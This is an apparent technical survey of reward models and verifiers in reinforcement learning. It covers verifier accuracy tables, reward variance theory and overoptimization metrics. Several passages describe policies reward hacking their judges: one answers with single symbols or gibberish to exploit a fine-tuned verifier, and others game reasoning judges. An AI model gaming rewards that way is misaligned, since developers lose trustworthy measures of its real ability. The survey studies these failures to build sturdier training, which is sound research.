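In mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong, a more accurate judge can also be easier to hack. Huang and colleagues studied verifiers, which see the reference answer and decide only whether the policy's answer is equivalent to it. Many developers use programs with hand-written rules as verifiers. These almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject some right ones, such as 45° when the reference answer is π/4. On average, they accepted only about 86% of right answers.

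This share fell when stronger models wrote the answers, partly because stronger models can solve problems whose answers have more complicated forms. A more capable policy can therefore make even a rule-based checker less reliable. Good answers go unrewarded because of these errors, so a policy can't exploit them to raise its score, but they limit how much it learns.

Huang and colleagues added a language model to recheck the answers that the program rejected. They fine-tuned one such model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to make it more accurate. Precision and recall in the table cover only the answers that the program rejected. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the model accepts. The last column gives the best average score that a Qwen2.5 7B policy reached on six mathematics benchmarks.

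| Second check | Precision | Recall | Policy's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| Original 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |
| general-verifier, another fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning the verifier improved both measures of its accuracy but removed most of the benefit. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply while the reward based on GPT-4o's checks fell. The policy had started answering with single symbols or gibberish. On a second mathematics dataset, the best score was 55.5 with the fine-tuned verifier and 58.7 with rules alone. On general science questions, the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored 35.9, down from 36.4 before training, while training with rules alone raised the score to 41.4.

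General-verifier was the most accurate of the three models and the policy did not hack it, so accuracy isn't harmful in itself. But testing on ordinary answers couldn't reveal that the fine-tuned verifier was prone to accepting worthless ones.

The original 1.5B model and general-verifier also accepted many such worthless answers in a separate test, although neither was hacked during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original model's errors. If so, a verifier that is safe for one policy may fail with a stronger one. Another explanation, based on the exposure account, is that the policy too rarely wrote the worthless answers that the original model accepted.

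### Size against known tricks

The same test shows how resistance to simple tricks changes with size. Huang and colleagues gave each verifier worthless answers to 471 problems. The table gives the percentage of problems on which it accepted a meaningless symbol:

| Model family | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 44.4 | 29.7 | – | – | 18.9 |
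| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 23.6 | 22.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | – |

Larger models usually did better, but not with every increase in size. Qwen2.5 32B accepted another kind of worthless answer 16.6% of the time, while the 14B and 72B versions never accepted it. Specialization also mattered, since the 72B mathematics model accepted far more symbols than the general 1.5B model did.

The most resistant verifiers were small. The 0.5B version of xVerify, a model trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted only 0.2% of the symbols. When the 3B version supplied the second check during training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's checks, and the policy kept improving until the end of the run. For this task, the right training made a verifier more resistant than a hundredfold increase in size did.

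Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning makes a verifier easier to manipulate, because the policy's answer can influence the reasoning and through it the verdict. Liu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since policies hacked the answer-only judges most clearly. But a verifier with the reference answer only has to compare the policy's answer with it, whereas a judge of open-ended writing has to decide what makes an answer good. Reasoning may help a judge do this but make a verifier less reliable.

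General reward models show a similar pattern. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs containing a good answer and one that used a known trick. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, and the 20B model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Some models did worse than chance on particular tricks. When the trick was removing expressions of uncertainty, one 3B model preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs. The models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that developers can't rely on size alone when choosing among existing reward models.

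### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also be perfectly accurate and still train a policy poorly. Accuracy usually means the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. But reinforcement learning depends on those differences, and if all the policy's answers get nearly the same score, the reward provides little signal for favoring one over another.

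In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound depends on reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt. It is proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is 10 times larger. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy.

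A small example shows how a less accurate reward model can teach faster. Suppose a policy gives each of three answers a third of the time:

| Answer | Gold reward | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.0003 | 0.17 |

Consider the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each answer and turns those numbers into probabilities with a softmax. For a small training step of size η, the average gold reward changes by approximately:

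η × sum over answers of p² × (gold reward − average gold reward) × (proxy score − average proxy score)

Here p is the probability of each answer, which is 1/3. The result is 0.0022η with the accurate reward model and 0.028η with the less accurate one, which ranks one pair wrongly. The policy therefore improves 12.5 times as fast at first with the less accurate reward model.

That mistake does no lasting harm because both reward models rank A first. If the less accurate one ranked C first, training with it would eventually lead the policy to give the worst answer. Accuracy therefore still affects which answer the policy ends up giving, while variance affects how quickly it gets there.

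The result also depends on the training method. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which removes the difference in spread in this example, so the accurate reward model would improve the policy twice as fast as the other one. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

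In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy against six proxies, with a larger reward model as the gold reward. They first put all the reward models on a common scale so that differences in variance didn't just come from larger units. One proxy was the gold reward with its scores squeezed together, which preserved every ranking but reduced the variance to 0.111. The other five had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly.

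The squeezed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than the less accurate proxies. Over the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training on one proxy even worked better than training directly on the gold reward. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations cover very few reward models, and including the artificial squeezed one helps make accuracy look unimportant.

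The advantage of a less accurate proxy can also be temporary. In longer runs, the gold reward leveled off sooner with a proxy and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues note that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to hacking.

They also proved that the best reward model depends on the policy, and confirmed this in experiments with four public reward models and several policies. A capability gap could therefore also slow the policy's improvement, even if the policy never found a blind spot. A reward model that can't distinguish a strong policy's good answers from its excellent ones may score them nearly the same. The link to the capability gap is an inference, since their experiments did not vary the gap systematically.

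### Testing reward models under optimization

Developers can test a reward model more directly by optimizing against it and checking the results. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduce such a test to a single number. They use best-of-n and fit Gao and colleagues' law to the gold scores and to the proxy scores. If f is the gold curve, g is the proxy curve and x is the square root of the KL divergence, the degree of overoptimization is:

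γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f)

A value of zero means that the two curves match. Suppose the proxy score is g = x and the gold score is f = x(1 − βx). Up to x = 2.5, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces γ by more than half, from 0.5 to 0.2.

Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 reward models on mathematics problems, using two policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters and up to 1,024 answers per problem. Reward models with a lower γ produced better results in separate tests with best-of-n and PPO, and γ explained more than 70% of the variation in performance in the PPO tests. But measuring γ took over 500,000 model runs for each reward model, so they looked for a test that could predict it with less compute.

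Scores on the math part of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, explained at most about 3% of the variation in γ. This part pairs correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by an early version of GPT-4. The human solutions average 219 tokens, while solutions that spell out each step average about 407. A reward model can therefore score well by recognizing the style of the correct solutions without checking the math.

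A better test used three right and three wrong solutions to each problem, drawn from a variety of models. The reward model got credit for a problem only if it scored every right solution above every wrong one. Scores on this test explained 84% to 94% of the variation in γ. Selecting the best of many answers gives a reward model many chances to make a mistake, and a test with several comparisons per problem reflects that better than a single pair does.

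The test that best predicts γ may not be the most useful. One test explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in performance after PPO, while another explained over 83% of the variation in performance. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and recommend using γ to check tests rather than as a target when designing them.

Best-of-n with 1,024 answers also reaches only about 6 nats of KL divergence. A reward model could therefore have a low γ and still fail after hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier did. Kim and colleagues' method can help a developer avoid a bad reward model, but it doesn't show that a reward model is safe for a long training run.

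### When there is no larger model

When the policy is already the strongest model available, a developer can't use a more capable reward model, so the judge has to be an earlier model, a copy of the policy, or a new reward model built from one of them. The method that gave Liu and colleagues' judges the highest gold scores isn't available either, because the training judge has to imitate the reasoning of a stronger judge. When their reasoning judges had no such reasoning to imitate, the policies hacked them much as they hacked the answer-only judges.

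The developer can still use more computation for each judgment, but this takes a lot of hardware. Liu and colleagues used as many GPUs to run their reasoning judges as to train the policies. The extra computation may also fix only the errors that come from too little reasoning, since more reasoning can't supply knowledge that the judge doesn't have.

Some methods improve results without a stronger judge. Ackermann and colleagues found that a weaker judge with gradient regularization matched the results of a stronger judge without regularization. In Zhou's self-play with Gemma 3 12B, having the judge commit to its own answer before grading prevented the rise in approval in all three runs. Both experiments used grade-school mathematics. Ackermann's judge was given the reference answer, and Zhou's could usually solve the problems itself. A developer training the strongest available model on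 problems it can't yet solve has neither advantage.
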